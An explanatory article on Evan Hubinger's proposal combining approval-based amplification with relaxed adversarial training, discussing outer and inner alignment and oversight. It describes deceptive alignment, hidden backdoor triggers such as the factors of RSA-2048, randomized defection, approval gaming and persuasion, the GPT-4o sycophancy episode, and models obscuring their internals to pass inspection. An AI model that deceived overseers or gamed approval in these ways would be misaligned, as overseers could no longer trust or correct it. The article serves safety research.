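# Approval-based amplification with relaxed adversarial training (Hubinger's Proposal 4)

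## What does the proposal train a model to do?

Approval-based amplification with relaxed adversarial training is a proposed way to train an advanced AI system so that people can rely on it. A human overseer scores the model's answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. While judging an answer, the overseer can ask the model questions, which should help when the answer is too hard for a person to judge alone. The overseer also estimates how likely the model is to do something catastrophic, and training lowers that estimate.

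The method is the fourth of eleven compared in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020). Evan Hubinger, then a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, posted the comparison in May 2020 on the AI Alignment Forum, a discussion site for researchers, and released it as a paper that December. By September 2026 he was alignment science lead at the AI company Anthropic, according to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026). In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), which he posted under the name evhub, he called most current language models "pretty well aligned" but said he was still very worried about future ones.

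Hubinger wrote the comparison because most earlier researchers had examined a single proposal, and most had considered only whether its training objective was good. He wanted every proposal to also explain why training would produce a model that pursues the objective. All eleven proposals assume that advanced AI will come from roughly current machine learning. In a 2020 Future of Life Institute podcast interview, *Evan Hubinger on Inner Alignment, Outer Alignment, and Proposals for Building Safe Advanced AI*, he explained this choice by saying that there may well be surprises, but nobody knows which, so researchers should first try to solve the case without them.

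The versions of the proposals are Hubinger's own, chosen for analysis, and the people who invented or support the underlying ideas might not endorse them. He ordered the list for ease of teaching, so this proposal's position as fourth is not a ranking.

### Four criteria and one particular worry

Hubinger asks the same four questions about each proposal. *Outer alignment* is whether we would like a model that really pursued the training objective. Maximizing a paperclip factory's output fails this test because the objective leaves out everything else people care about. *Inner alignment* is whether training yields a model that really pursues the objective. For example, a model trained on mazes in which a green arrow always marks the exit may learn to head for exits or for green arrows, and its training scores would be the same either way.

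The other two criteria are *training competitiveness*, which means that a leading developer could use the procedure without losing its lead, and *performance competitiveness*, which means that the finished model could do the work people want advanced AI to do. Hubinger includes them because a developer could be safe by building nothing, but that would do nothing about the systems everyone else is building.

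The inner alignment failure that worries Hubinger most is *deceptive alignment*, in which a model with other goals behaves well in training so that training won't change it. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) introduced the idea with a toy case. An agent moves around a three-by-three grid. The designers reward it for reaching corner A, but its own goal is to reach corner B as often as possible over five runs. The first two runs are training, and if the agent goes to B in either of them, the designers' algorithm rewrites its goal to A. If the agent heads for B at once, it gets there only once. If it goes to A in both training runs, it keeps its goal and can go to B in the other three, so an agent with the wrong goal does better by behaving well in training.

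"Risks from Learned Optimization" lists three conditions for deceptive alignment, in which a model pursues the training objective only to keep its own goals from being modified. The model must have a goal that extends past the next update to its parameters, know enough about the training process to work out what training selects for, and expect the threat of modification to end eventually. The first condition matters most for this proposal, because a model that cares only about its current answer has no reason to protect its goals.

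### Building the training signal

The basic component is what Hubinger calls the amplification operator, Amp(M), a procedure in which a human, H, answers a question with access to the model, M. H might split a hard question into parts, give the parts to M, check the replies against one another and put together an answer. This is meant to produce better answers than either H or M could give alone. Hubinger notes that M can take H's place in some fixed share of cases, or more often when M is confident, which would save a lot of human labour.

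The simplest use of this operator is *imitative amplification*. Amp(M) answers a question, and M is trained to give the same answer unaided. With a language model, success is usually measured by the probability that M assigns to the text H and M produced together. Once M has improved, H has a better assistant, so Amp(M) produces better answers for M to imitate, and the process repeats. In theory it approaches HCH ("Humans Consulting HCH"), an unlimited tree of humans who consult one another.

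Approval-based amplification uses the same amplification operator as imitative amplification but a different training signal. M first answers a question, then Amp(M), which is H with access to M, reads the answer and scores it. Training pushes M to maximize that score rather than to copy an answer from Amp(M). M may therefore give an answer that H would never have written, and any answer that earns a high score counts as success. For the same reason, the process does not in general approach HCH.

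The second half of the proposal deals with catastrophe, and Hubinger takes it from the previous two schemes on his list. In the first, H periodically inspects M with M's help, using transparency tools (methods for reading what goes on inside a neural network) and searching for inputs that make M misbehave. In the second, H's verdict becomes part of the training, and M learns to lower the probability of catastrophe as Amp(M) assesses it. This is *relaxed adversarial training*, which penalizes the model for situations in which the overseer expects unacceptable behaviour, even if nobody can construct them, whereas ordinary adversarial training needs an actual input on which the model fails.

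Hubinger describes the combination in words and leaves the weighting open. One simple way to write it is

score = approval − λ × (estimated probability of catastrophe),

where λ sets how many points of approval a given amount of danger costs. He adds that in practice H can give one number for both, since a judgement that M is dangerous is already a form of disapproval.

### One round of training

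Suppose a town waterworks has had two pump failures in one winter, and its operators ask M how to change their maintenance schedule. The numbers below are illustrative.

M answers twice. In its first answer, it proposes staggered inspections and a stock of spare bearings. In its second, it proposes the same measures and adds that an automatic controller, which the staff cannot override, should operate the shut-off valves.

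H is not a pump engineer, so H consults M about each answer. H asks which parts usually fail first, what would happen under this schedule if two pumps broke down in the same week, and why plants of this kind keep a manual override. By design, the M that advises H is the same M that wrote the answers.

H then scores the quality of each answer. The controller would probably prevent a few more failures, so the first answer gets 7 out of 10 and the second gets 8. H also looks at each answer, and at whatever the transparency tools show of the computation behind it, to estimate how likely M is to act catastrophically, at the waterworks or elsewhere. An answer that quietly removes human control is a bad sign, so H puts the probability at 1% based on the first answer and 5% based on the second. With λ at 100, the first scores 7 − 1 = 6 and the second 8 − 5 = 3, which reverses their ranking on quality.

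The training algorithm now adjusts M's parameters. A common method makes answers that scored above the average, here 4.5, more likely and those that scored below it less likely. M becomes a little more likely to propose staggered inspections and a little less likely to propose controllers without an override.

In the next round, the operators want a five-year plan for replacing the pumps, and H judges M's answer with the help of the updated M. H can now judge a harder answer than before if training has made M better at explaining pumps. But H's judgement may get worse if training has made M better at sounding right, and the loop contains no outside check that would show which has happened.

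### Why the signal is myopic

Hubinger calls this kind of training signal *myopic* because each output gets its own score, and later rewards do not count towards it. H scored the maintenance schedule before any pump had run on it, so the score stays the same if the pumps fail a year later. M also gets no extra reward for an answer that makes H easier to please the next week.

Ordinary reinforcement learning rewards an agent for its actions and trains it to maximize the sum r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where r₁ is the reward for the current step and γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. Myopic training sets γ to zero, so the agent is trained to maximize only r₁.

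A model trained this way can still give farsighted advice, because the overseer can supply the foresight. A chess teacher can praise a sound opening move without waiting to see who wins. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) built a training method on this principle at Google DeepMind. They add an approval term to the immediate reward. This term is the overseer's estimate of how much an action improves future prospects, and it can't depend on what the action actually led to. They also proved that an agent under this objective has an incentive to influence only the current state and the current scores, while an ordinary agent has an incentive to influence all the later ones too.

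One of their experiments compared the myopic method with ordinary reinforcement learning. A language model wrote test cases for a programming problem, then a program to pass them. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, it learned to write tests that all had the same correct output, which made the program trivial to write. Under the myopic method, the model got no reward in the first step for the program's later success, and it did not learn the trick.

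Farquhar and colleagues point out that the model still has an incentive to impress the overseer with its present answer. A model trained this way might also plan ahead anyway. Myopic training concerns how the model is scored, and it does not guarantee *myopic cognition*, in which a model chooses each output by a fixed standard without regard to later consequences.

Hubinger points to two existing methods for the training algorithm, both from work on game-playing agents. In the first, *Deep TAMER* (Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues, 2017), a person watches an agent play and gives it numerical feedback. A neural network learns to predict the feedback, and at every step the agent takes the action with the highest predicted score. Fifteen minutes of feedback produced agents that played the Atari game Bowling better than humans, often including the people who had trained them. A learned predictor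 would presumably be attractive for a slow and resource-intensive overseer such as Amp(M).

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, Arumugam, Lee and colleagues (2019) started from the observation that people stop praising good behaviour once the learner has settled into it. Human feedback is therefore more like a comparison with the agent's current behaviour than a fixed reward. Their algorithm uses each signal (+1, 0 or −1) directly as the direction in which to shift the agent's behaviour, and agents learned tasks in Minecraft from 10 to 15 minutes of feedback. The algorithm differs slightly from Hubinger's description because it spreads each signal over several recent actions, but this matters little when the unit of training is a single answer. A larger difference is that the trainer had no help from the agent in either experiment, so neither tested amplification.

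### How the signal differs from its neighbours'

Three other schemes on Hubinger's list also rely on a human who judges or writes with AI help. Two of them are *recursive reward modelling* and *debate*. In recursive reward modelling, a separate model learns what to reward from Amp(M)'s feedback, and M maximizes that learned reward. In debate, M argues against a copy of itself in front of a human judge, and the opponent's objections help the judge in roughly the way that M's advice helps the human in Amp(M).

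| Scheme | What training pushes M to do | What the overseer supplies | Span of the signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitative amplification | Match the answer of Amp(M) | An answer | One answer |
| Approval-based amplification | Maximize the approval of Amp(M) | A score for M's answer | One answer |
| Recursive reward modelling | Maximize a reward learned from Amp(M) | Feedback that trains a reward model | Can cover many steps |
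| Debate | Win the argument | A verdict on the debate | One whole debate |

The last column reflects a trade-off. Hubinger notes that recursive reward modelling could teach M long-term strategies that short-term approval gives it no incentive to learn, but a reward that covers many steps may make it impossible to check that M treats each step by itself. Approval-based amplification gives up the long-term signal but leaves that check possible. Like imitation, it trains M on one answer at a time, but it has no fixed target, so the result depends on how well H and M can judge what M produces.

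## Is approval from an amplified overseer a safe thing to maximize?

Approval-based amplification gives M no fixed answer to copy, so its safety depends on which answers would win the most approval. Hubinger approaches this question by considering a perfectly trained model. In an earlier forum post, he called a training objective *outer aligned at optimum* if every model with the lowest possible loss (L(M) = min L, where the loss L is the penalty that training reduces) is at least trying to do what we want. Such a model can still make honest mistakes.

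No real training run reaches the minimum of its loss. Hubinger still thinks it is worth asking how a model at that minimum would behave because of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop tracking what people care about once they optimize hard for it. An objective may work well today only because current models are too weak to find the strange answers on which it fails, and stronger models will find more of them. If even the perfect model would be acceptable, optimizing harder is less risky, although an imperfect model could still go wrong.

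### What perfect training would produce

To follow the training over time, label the successive versions of the model M₀, M₁, M₂ and so on.

Take imitative amplification first, and write Amp(M) as H(M) to keep the human in view. If training works perfectly, M₁ gives the same answers as H(M₀), M₂ gives the same answers as H(M₁), and so on:

M₃ = H(M₂) = H(H(M₁)) = H(H(H(M₀))).

We can replace each model with the human it copies, until the only model left is M₀ at the bottom. As the number of rounds grows, M₀ moves further down, and in the limit only humans remain. H can ask several questions at each step, so these humans form a tree, which is called HCH.

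In approval-based amplification, M₁ gives whatever answer H would score highest after consulting M₀. Write best[H(M)] for the highest-scoring of all possible answers when H judges with M's help. Then

M₃ = best[H(M₂)] = best[H(best[H(M₁)])] = best[H(best[H(best[H(M₀)])])].

Each level still contains a model that searches for the answer H would like best, and H judges that answer using advice from the same kind of search one round earlier. Hubinger draws this as a tree in which humans alternate with approval-maximizing models, from the newest models at the top to the oldest at the bottom.

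A model that gives the answers HCH would most approve of would be the result of a different scheme, not the limit of this one. A developer could build it by first training a model to imitate HCH and then training a second model to maximize the first model's approval. Only the model at the top would maximize approval, and everything below it would be (imitated) humans.

### Why a guarantee is hard to give

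The case for HCH is that all the optimization in it comes from people whom developers can choose and instruct, but this is far from a proof that it's safe. One reader of Hubinger's post replied that human society is also made up of humans, and it often does things that no single intelligent person would decide to do. Others worried that a misleading argument or a blackmail threat could corrupt one person in the tree and then spread through that person's messages. Hubinger was fairly sceptical of these worries, and thought that a carefully instructed HCH was more likely to be too weak than to be misaligned.

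For the mixed tree, we would also need to know what each model will output, which means knowing which possible answer its own overseer would rate highest. Hubinger concludes that a guarantee "seems quite difficult", especially since the models may game the approval signal.

Suppose staff at the waterworks from the earlier example ask M why the pumps failed. M could answer that there is a 60% chance grit wore out the bearings and recommend opening one pump to check. Or it could blame voltage swings with complete confidence and list a dozen supporting observations, four of which are false. The first answer is much better, but H may not recognize that. The scores below are illustrative, out of 10.

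| Answer | Real quality | H's score alone | H's score with good advice | H's score with advice that only sounds good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grit, 60% sure | 8 | 6 | 8 | 6 |
| Voltage, certain | 3 | 9 | 4 | 9 |

An unaided H rewards the wrong answer. Amplification is meant to put H in the fourth column, where the adviser finds the four false observations. But the adviser too was trained to win H's approval. If H prefers advice that is reassuring or merely fluent, the adviser will probably share the answer's weakness, and H will end up in the last column.

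Maximizing H's approval makes the problem worse than occasional bad scoring alone would. H's score for any answer is the answer's quality plus an error. The errors might roughly cancel over a random handful of answers, but a search for the highest score favours answers with large positive errors, and a search over more answers can find larger ones.

Wei Dai explained this in terms of a training algorithm, in reply to *Reinforcement Learning in the Iterated Amplification Framework* (William_S, 2019), a post by the researcher William Saunders. If some answer exploits a flaw in the overseer, a long enough training run will eventually sample it. The answer gets a high score, so the algorithm makes it more likely, until M gives it most of the time. Saunders agreed and suggested two possible solutions, which he said still needed to be worked out. The overseer could use more computing power on each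 answer as training samples more of them, which works if, for every deceptive answer, some finite level of scrutiny would always catch it. Or the overseer could reject anything doubtful, but it would then reject many good answers too.

### Scoring closeness instead of quality

One possible repair keeps the human score but changes what it measures. H first writes down an answer, then looks at M's answer and scores how close the two are. M now does best by giving the answer H would have given before seeing M's, so the tree again contains no models. Hubinger mentions in a footnote that approval-based amplification could recover HCH in this way.

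His earlier post was much less hopeful, because H still has to read M's answer before scoring it. Suppose H has written that grit wore out the bearings. M replies that the real cause was voltage, and adds a persuasive paragraph on why this "comes to the same thing" as what H meant. H may well score it as close. Ordinary imitative training does not have this weakness, because a computer measures the distance between the two answers and can't be persuaded by M's argument.

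Even when the repair works, it penalizes answers that are better than anything H would have thought of, because they are different. Such answers are a large part of the reason for using approval.

### Is imitation really different?

Saunders doubted that imitation avoids the problem. If the human whom M imitates is free to work in any way, that human could use M to search through every possible answer for the one with the highest score, and then give that answer. A model that imitates this human would also game the score. In his 2019 post, Saunders compared an imitation update with an approval update and argued that, with perfect training and unlimited computing, both lead to the answer that the amplified overseer scores highest.

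Wei Dai and Rohin Shah objected that this was not what people meant by imitation. Saunders's imitation update sampled many answers, asked the overseer to rate them and trained M on the highest-rated one, which is an indirect form of approval training. In normal imitation, M copies whatever the overseer would say, and a cautious overseer might search only a little. Hubinger agreed with them. Saunders answered that his point was about what imitation allows by default. Developers could tell the human to do only limited searches, but someone would have to work out which limited searches are safe and whether the system would still be capable enough to be useful.

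If Saunders is right, Hubinger's argument depends heavily on the instructions given to the humans, and a fair comparison should allow restrictions on approval as well. Saunders suggested a few in the comments on Hubinger's post. An automatic check could discard any answer outside a class known to be safe, such as direct quotations from human-written text. A sceptical judge could quickly reject anything hard to understand, and a model trained to imitate that judge could reject anything unlike the training examples. Even so, Saunders thought imitation more likely to be safe wherever it can solve a problem without search, and wanted to use approval only where imitation falls short. The remaining disagreement with Hubinger is mostly about how often imitation would fall short.

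A participant in an earlier email discussion with Hubinger, Saunders and Paul Christiano, who named HCH, reported that Saunders thought approval-based amplification could also be outer aligned, and that Christiano presumably agreed. The participant did not understand why, and Saunders had not yet given a full argument. Christiano's reported objection to imitation was that once the overseer becomes much more capable than the model in training, the model can't copy the overseer's answers, and its closest attempt may be a bad answer. For example, half of a brilliant repair plan could be worse than a simple plan that M fully understands. An approval score could favour the simple plan, whereas imitation would need a sophisticated notion of "close" to do so.

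### Approval-directed agents

Paul Christiano's reasons for thinking approval is a good target go back to his idea of an *approval-directed agent*. His *Abstract approval-direction* defines this as an agent that picks the action its human operator would consider best "upon reflection", rather than picking a goal and then pursuing it. If the agent considered taking its user's brain apart to learn the user's wishes more exactly, it would easily predict that the user would disapprove, and so it would not do it.

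Christiano also argues that judging actions is manageable. Suppose one of two boxes contains a diamond and the agent has to choose one. The overseer only needs to know which box is the better bet given what the agent knows, not where the diamond is. The overseer would therefore need to understand everything the agent understands but no more, and AI assistants might make that possible. In approval-based amplification, M is the assistant that helps H.

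Whether approval is safe to maximize depends on *when* the human judges. Abram Demski (2018), in *Stable Pointers to Value II*, distinguished agents that plan to obtain a high evaluation from agents that maximize human approval of each individual action. Steven Byrnes, a researcher on the safety of brain-like AI, restated the contrast in March 2026. If an agent seeks a high evaluation later, brainwashing the overseer is a good plan, because the brainwashed overseer will approve. If the agent instead seeks the overseer's current approval of its plans, the same plan fails, because a person who has not been brainwashed does not want to be.

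Approval-based amplification gets only part of this protection. Its myopic signal removes any reward for changing H over the following weeks. But H scores an answer after reading it, so if the answer has shifted H's standards by unfair means, H scores it by the shifted standards. A model that chooses answers H would endorse now could therefore look the same on honest answers as a model that chooses answers H will score highly after reading them. Whenever a manipulative answer is available, the second model scores higher, so it is the optimum. Christiano concedes that any version trained on real human judgements will optimize the agent's actions until "merely viewing them will distort the human's judgment", and some researchers consider this fatal.

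Christiano suggests that making the agent's internal steps approval-directed as well might avoid this problem. H would presumably not approve of the step "look for mistakes in H's judgement", even if the result would fool H. This would help only if H could see some of M's reasoning, so it depends on the oversight half of the proposal.

Byrnes's restatement should not count as support for Hubinger's version, because Byrnes rejects iterated amplification, the family of schemes it belongs to, and doesn't think any of its algorithms would work very well. He wanted to salvage the idea of approval-directed agents by separating it from amplification. He models these agents on human pride. Someone who admires an honest friend usually won't trick that friend into thinking they are honest too, because they can already imagine the friend disapproving of the trick. Byrnes takes this as a sign that such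 motives are compatible with powerful general intelligence, but says he has no plan for building them into an AI. A human could not inspect the billions of plans an AI might consider, so the AI would need a learned model of the human. That model might come to differ from the real person, and it could not judge ideas the person doesn't understand.

### Evidence that approval can be gamed

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, that made it flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge them towards impulsive actions. The company began to withdraw the update three days after completing the release. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the training had included a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and several other changes together weakened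 the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter statement, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

Before the release, some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but a small group of users who had tried the update liked it, and OpenAI followed the users' judgment. The company was therefore relying partly on user approval to check for a fault in user approval. None of this involved an amplified overseer. Ordinary users rated replies to their own messages without help, and their ratings were only one part of the training.

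*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) is a more controlled test of how far AI can move human judgement. It reports four preregistered experiments with 6,923 people. In the first, participants rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again. AI moved them 8.2 points further than ordinary online workers did and 4.6 points further than elite debaters did. The debaters, who included four world champions, had chosen the topics and prepared for about eight hours. In the last experiment, AI increased charitable donations over a neutral conversation by more than three times as much as professional canvassers did.

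The AI's lead over coached debaters disappeared when the researchers limited it to messages of human length at human speed. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation without the limit and about 12 with it. Across the groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of *accurate* claims did, and participants mostly could not tell which claims were false. This is close to the voltage answer in the table above. It also suggests that keeping M's answers short and giving H time to check them would be a simple precaution, though even the slowed-down AI did as well as some of the best debaters in the world.

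Among the people the researchers contacted again five to ten months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. That fading would matter little here, because H scores an answer soon after reading it and the training uses that score. A larger difference from the proposal is that the participants had no assistant to check the claims. The researchers had also told the AI to persuade, and agreeing with a policy is not quite the same as approving of an answer.

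In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025), Engels, Baek and colleagues studied overseers that are weaker than the models they oversee. They had language models play four games in which an overseer tries to stop another model from deceiving it or escaping. They then fitted curves relating skill at each game to general ability, using Elo ratings, as in chess. A 400-point gap in a game means the stronger player should win about ten times out of eleven.

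They used these curves to calculate the chances of success for *nested* oversight, in which a trusted model oversees a stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of an even stronger one, and so on. With a gap of 400 points in general ability between the first overseer and the final model, the chance of success was 51.7% in a debate game, 13.5% in the party game Mafia, 10.0% in finding backdoors hidden in code, and 9.4% in a simulated escape from an AI company. The chances multiply along the chain, so each added step can lower the overall chance of success. If ten rounds each had an independent 95% chance of success, all ten would succeed only about 60% of the time.

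The tree of approval-maximizers has the same kind of chain, but these percentages don't apply to it because no human took part in the games. In most of them, the overseer also lacked an adviser as strong as the model it was watching, and Amp(M) is supposed to provide one. The debate judge came closest to having such an adviser, because it could hear two capable models argue. Debate also had by far the best result, but the games differ in too many other ways to attribute that to the help the judge received.

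In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind tested an amplified overseer, in the basic sense of a human judging with AI help. They asked people to check the accuracy of 1,918 sentences written by the company's Gemini models. Individual raters working alone were right 75.1% of the time, and an AI fact-checker was right 87.7% of the time. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, the raters' majority verdict was right 71.3% of the time, compared with 60.5% for the AI. The best combination was right 91.3% of the time, using the AI's verdict in the confident cases and giving the rest to humans who could see the evidence the AI had found.

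Raters relied too much on the AI when they saw its explanation, verdict and confidence, even if it was wrong, but not when they saw only search results and quotations. H might therefore do better to ask M for evidence than for an opinion. But as raters got better with practice, the evidence stopped helping and the more leading kinds of help became harmful. The experiment was also easier than the proposal because the raters' verdicts were not used to train Gemini or the fact-checker, so training had not pushed either model towards false claims that assisted raters would accept.

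## Can relaxed adversarial training stop the model from learning to deceive?

The approval score gives the same reward to a model that wants to help and to a model that behaves well only until training ends. Hubinger relies on relaxed adversarial training to prevent the second kind from arising. He developed the method in an earlier post, *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*, building on suggestions by Paul Christiano.

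### What the adversary looks for

The adversary searches for cases in which the model misbehaves, which Christiano defines as taking an action that isn't *acceptable*. He wants this standard to be strict enough that people can be happy with any model that always meets it and earns a high average reward, but lenient enough that meeting it doesn't make a hard task much harder. Honest mistakes are acceptable, and so is doing nothing interesting. For example, it is acceptable for M to wrongly blame the bearings for a pump failure, but not to lock the staff out of the valve controls.

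Some important inputs are impossible to construct, such as the exact messages and sensor readings that M will receive during a flood ten years from now. Christiano therefore lets the adversary produce a *pseudo-input*, a description of a possible input, such as "a message that arrives during a flood when no supervisor is reachable". He requires that M can still avoid unacceptable behavior on all pseudo-inputs easily enough, and that the adversary can easily find a pseudo-input on which M behaves unacceptably, if one exists.

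Broad descriptions help the adversary but can make M's task impossible. No model could pass a test on "inputs that would make M want to kill everyone", because the description itself stipulates that M fails. Christiano would exclude such descriptions and allow ones like "an input that contains X".

### Two versions of the penalty

Hubinger's first formula gives all the work to the amplified overseer. H, with M's help, names a pseudo-input on which M is particularly likely to recommend something unacceptable. Call this Adv(M). H and M then decide whether M is unacceptable on it, and C is 1 if they think so and 0 if they don't. The penalty is

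L = C(M, Adv(M)).

M avoids the penalty if Amp(M) can't find a situation in which it expects M to fail. But this version treats a far-fetched situation as seriously as a likely one, and it works only if someone has excluded the unfair descriptions. Hubinger's second version uses two probabilities instead, both of which Amp(M) estimates:

L = P(α(x) | x ∼ deploy) × P(C(M, x) | α(x), x ∼ deploy), with α = Adv(M).

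Here x is an input that M receives in deployment, and α(x) means that x fits the description α. The penalty is the probability that x fits α, multiplied by the probability that M behaves unacceptably when x fits α.

Suppose Amp(M) estimates that 2% of M's inputs at the waterworks will arrive during a flood with no supervisor reachable, and that M would seize the valve controls in 30% of those cases. The penalty is 0.02 × 0.30 = 0.006. A forged order from the mayor to switch off the alarms is rarer, at 0.1% of inputs, but M would obey it 90% of the time, so its penalty is 0.0009. The adversary should choose the flood. If training then cuts the 30% to 3%, the flood's penalty falls to 0.0006, and the forged order becomes the worst case the adversary can propose.

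The second version also makes unfair descriptions harmless. If the description is "an input on which M behaves unacceptably", the first probability is M's overall chance of failure and the second is 1, so their product is exactly what the penalty should measure. For any narrower description, the product cannot exceed that chance, and the penalty is too low whenever the adversary overlooks a way M can fail.

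### Rare failures and hidden triggers

The simplest hard case is a model that fails at random, but so rarely that nobody sees it happen in training. Suppose M behaves acceptably with the same unknown probability p at every step. It gets through n training steps without a failure and then runs for m steps in deployment. If every value of p seemed equally likely at the start, p now has the density (n+1)pⁿ. Averaging pᵐ over that density gives (n+1)/(m+n+1) as the chance that deployment goes perfectly, so the chance of at least one failure is

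m/(m + n + 1).

After 999,999 clean training steps, the chance of at least one failure is 0.1% over a deployment of 1,000 steps, 50% over a million steps and 90% over nine million. A widely used assistant would probably answer far more questions than any overseer could score, so a clean training record is not very reassuring. A disaster is much less likely if it takes several failures. Hubinger's numerical experiments suggest that the chance of d failures is very roughly the chance of one failure raised to the power d, so a 0.1% chance of one failure means about a one-in-a-million chance of two.

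Another approach is to estimate the chance of a rare output without waiting to see one. *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), compares methods for doing this in a very simple setting, where the rare event is that a language model ranks one particular token as the most likely to come next. ARC regards such estimates as a possible defence against worst-case behaviour, including deceptive alignment.

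The formula assumes that training and deployment look the same to M. A deceptive model will look for differences, and Christiano's example shows that it might find one the adversary can't reproduce in training. Cryptographers published RSA-2048, a very large product of two primes, as a factoring challenge. Suppose M behaves well unless its input contains the two primes. M can check them with one multiplication, but the adversary can't construct the input without factoring the number. Someone may still publish the factors years later, when M is in use.

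With pseudo-inputs, the adversary only has to write "an input that contains the factors of RSA-2048". Amp(M) must then judge what M would do with an input that nobody has seen. Hubinger gives a reason to think this is possible: a trigger affects M's behaviour only if M can recognize it, and Amp(M) includes M, so Amp(M) should know about every trigger that M knows about. However, a deceptive M would not volunteer this information, so H would have to find it with transparency tools.

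Another of Hubinger's triggers was a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers. When he wrote the post, nobody knew whether a proof could exist, so an adversary could not have constructed one. A model with this trigger would pass every test its trainers could devise, but it could still receive a proof as input in deployment if someone found one later.

If M can't distinguish training from deployment at all, it can still defect at random. If it cooperates with probability p at each step, its chance of surviving training and then defecting at least once is pⁿ(1 − pᵐ). This is highest when pᵐ = n/(m+n), which makes the chance of a defection in deployment m/(m+n). That is almost the same as for a model that is merely unreliable. Hiding the difference between training and deployment would therefore remove most of a deceptive model's advantage, but doing so is very hard.

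Hubinger also worries about models that are harmless now but would become deceptive if they had more time to think or learned more about their situation. The overseer would have to judge what such a model could become as well as what it does now.

### Can the overseer be trusted?

M is part of the overseer that judges it. Hubinger divides this difficulty into two problems. The *recursion problem* is how to keep Amp(M) acceptable when M is not, and the *oversight problem* is how an acceptable Amp(M) could correct an unacceptable M.

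He suggests addressing the recursion problem by keeping humans involved and letting H consult an older version of M that people already trust. Suppose the trusted version can reliably judge its successors for 100 updates. After 100 updates, H uses it to inspect the newest version. If something is wrong, H does a binary search through the earlier versions, which takes about seven inspections to find the update that introduced the fault. Training restarts from just before that update. The overseer only has to catch each bad model before it becomes able to fool its predecessor, rather than handle every possible bad model.

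For the oversight problem, let ε be the highest probability of unacceptable behaviour that people will tolerate. When Amp(M) puts the probability below ε, the true probability must also be below ε. When the true probability is above ε, there must be some pseudo-input that would convince Amp(M) of this, and the adversary must be able to find it without too much effort. These conditions are easier to meet if Amp(M) assumes that anything it can't understand may be dangerous, because a bad model then has to actively convince it otherwise.

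But an overseer that was only suspicious would reject every good model too. Hubinger therefore considers it most critical that a competitive model exists which Amp(M) can confidently verify as acceptable, and that training can find it without too much difficulty. Such a model has to be transparent enough for an overseer to rule out hidden failures. If no transparency method makes this possible, he writes, the approach "seems to have little chance of working".

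### What changes when M maximizes approval

Hubinger first combined this kind of oversight with imitation, where M gains nothing by impressing H. Approval training lets M gain directly from fooling H, which Hubinger warns could make M more prone to deception and more likely to hide facts from H during oversight. If H inspects M's internals, M may also learn to obscure them.

*Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* describes a hard case in which a model could contain its own prediction of what the overseer will find unacceptable, and use it to misbehave only when the overseer won't object. This case seems especially relevant to approval training, although Hubinger doesn't connect the two. Approval training rewards M for predicting H's judgement well, so it would presumably help M build such a predictor.

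On the other hand, approval training might produce a better overseer, because M also learns to give H more useful information, which H relies on when inspecting M. Hubinger doesn't say which effect he expects to be larger. The evidence about persuasion in the previous section is a reason to worry.

### Verifying that M is myopic

Searching M for deception directly may be too difficult. Hubinger would rather have Amp(M) check for a simpler property that rules out deceptive alignment. His main candidate is myopic cognition, since a myopic M has no reason to protect its goals. The penalty would then push M away from non-myopic thinking throughout training, before any deception had started.

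Hubinger wants to verify a property of the model M's mechanism because confirming a property of its behaviour would require trying every input. One possibility is to check that M's internal search never considers certain effects of its answers. He suggests that a similar restriction might arise naturally in an agent that updates its beliefs to match the world but doesn't act to make the world match them. If such restrictions are common, a myopic model might not be very hard to find.

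Even a perfect check for myopia would leave some dangers. One reader pointed out that an agent with a time horizon of one second would use up all the world's resources in half a second if that helped it in the next half-second. Hubinger agrees that myopia isn't enough to make a model acceptable, and he would combine it with an objective that is safe to pursue. Approval may not be such an objective, because a misleading answer earns its high score immediately.

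Does the myopic training signal at least make myopic cognition likely? The researcher Richard Ngo argued that it does not. Let V(s, a) be the overseer's approval of action a in situation s. Ngo showed that we can always construct a reward for ordinary, farsighted reinforcement learning that favours the same actions:

R(s, a, s′) = V(s, a) − γ max V(s′, a′),

where s′ is the next situation, a′ ranges over the actions available there, and γ is the weight on later rewards. Suppose H gives 8 points to ordering spare bearings, the best action in the next situation would get 5, and γ is 0.9. The farsighted agent receives 8 − 4.5 = 3.5 now and can expect future rewards worth 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, which again makes 8. The same behaviour is best under both methods, so a model that plans far ahead to work out which answer H will like can do equally well under either.

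Hubinger largely accepted this point about training. He said he cares much more about myopic cognition than myopic training, and that farsighted training might even produce a myopic model. But he denied that equivalent training setups necessarily produce equivalent models. For example, a model that imitates another agent will copy its odd habits, but one that directly pursues that agent's reward will not. So M's internal objective still matters, even if its training score doesn't reveal it.

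His defence works better for imitation than for approval. He argued that in imitative amplification the overseer considers only what it would do itself and never evaluates how effective M's actions would be. He said Ngo's modified scheme, in which a human evaluates M's output, looked more like approval-based amplification, and that he was somewhat sceptical of it. In this proposal, the training signal is therefore weak evidence that M thinks myopically, so the proposal depends almost entirely on the check.

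### Training M to pass the check

M can lower the oversight penalty by becoming acceptable or by making its internals harder to interpret. Hubinger acknowledges the risk that M will overfit the oversight signal, so that its internals pass inspection without meeting the acceptability condition. A reader of his post objected more strongly that training on an imperfect check makes bad behaviour harder to detect and essentially trains the AI to be deceptive.

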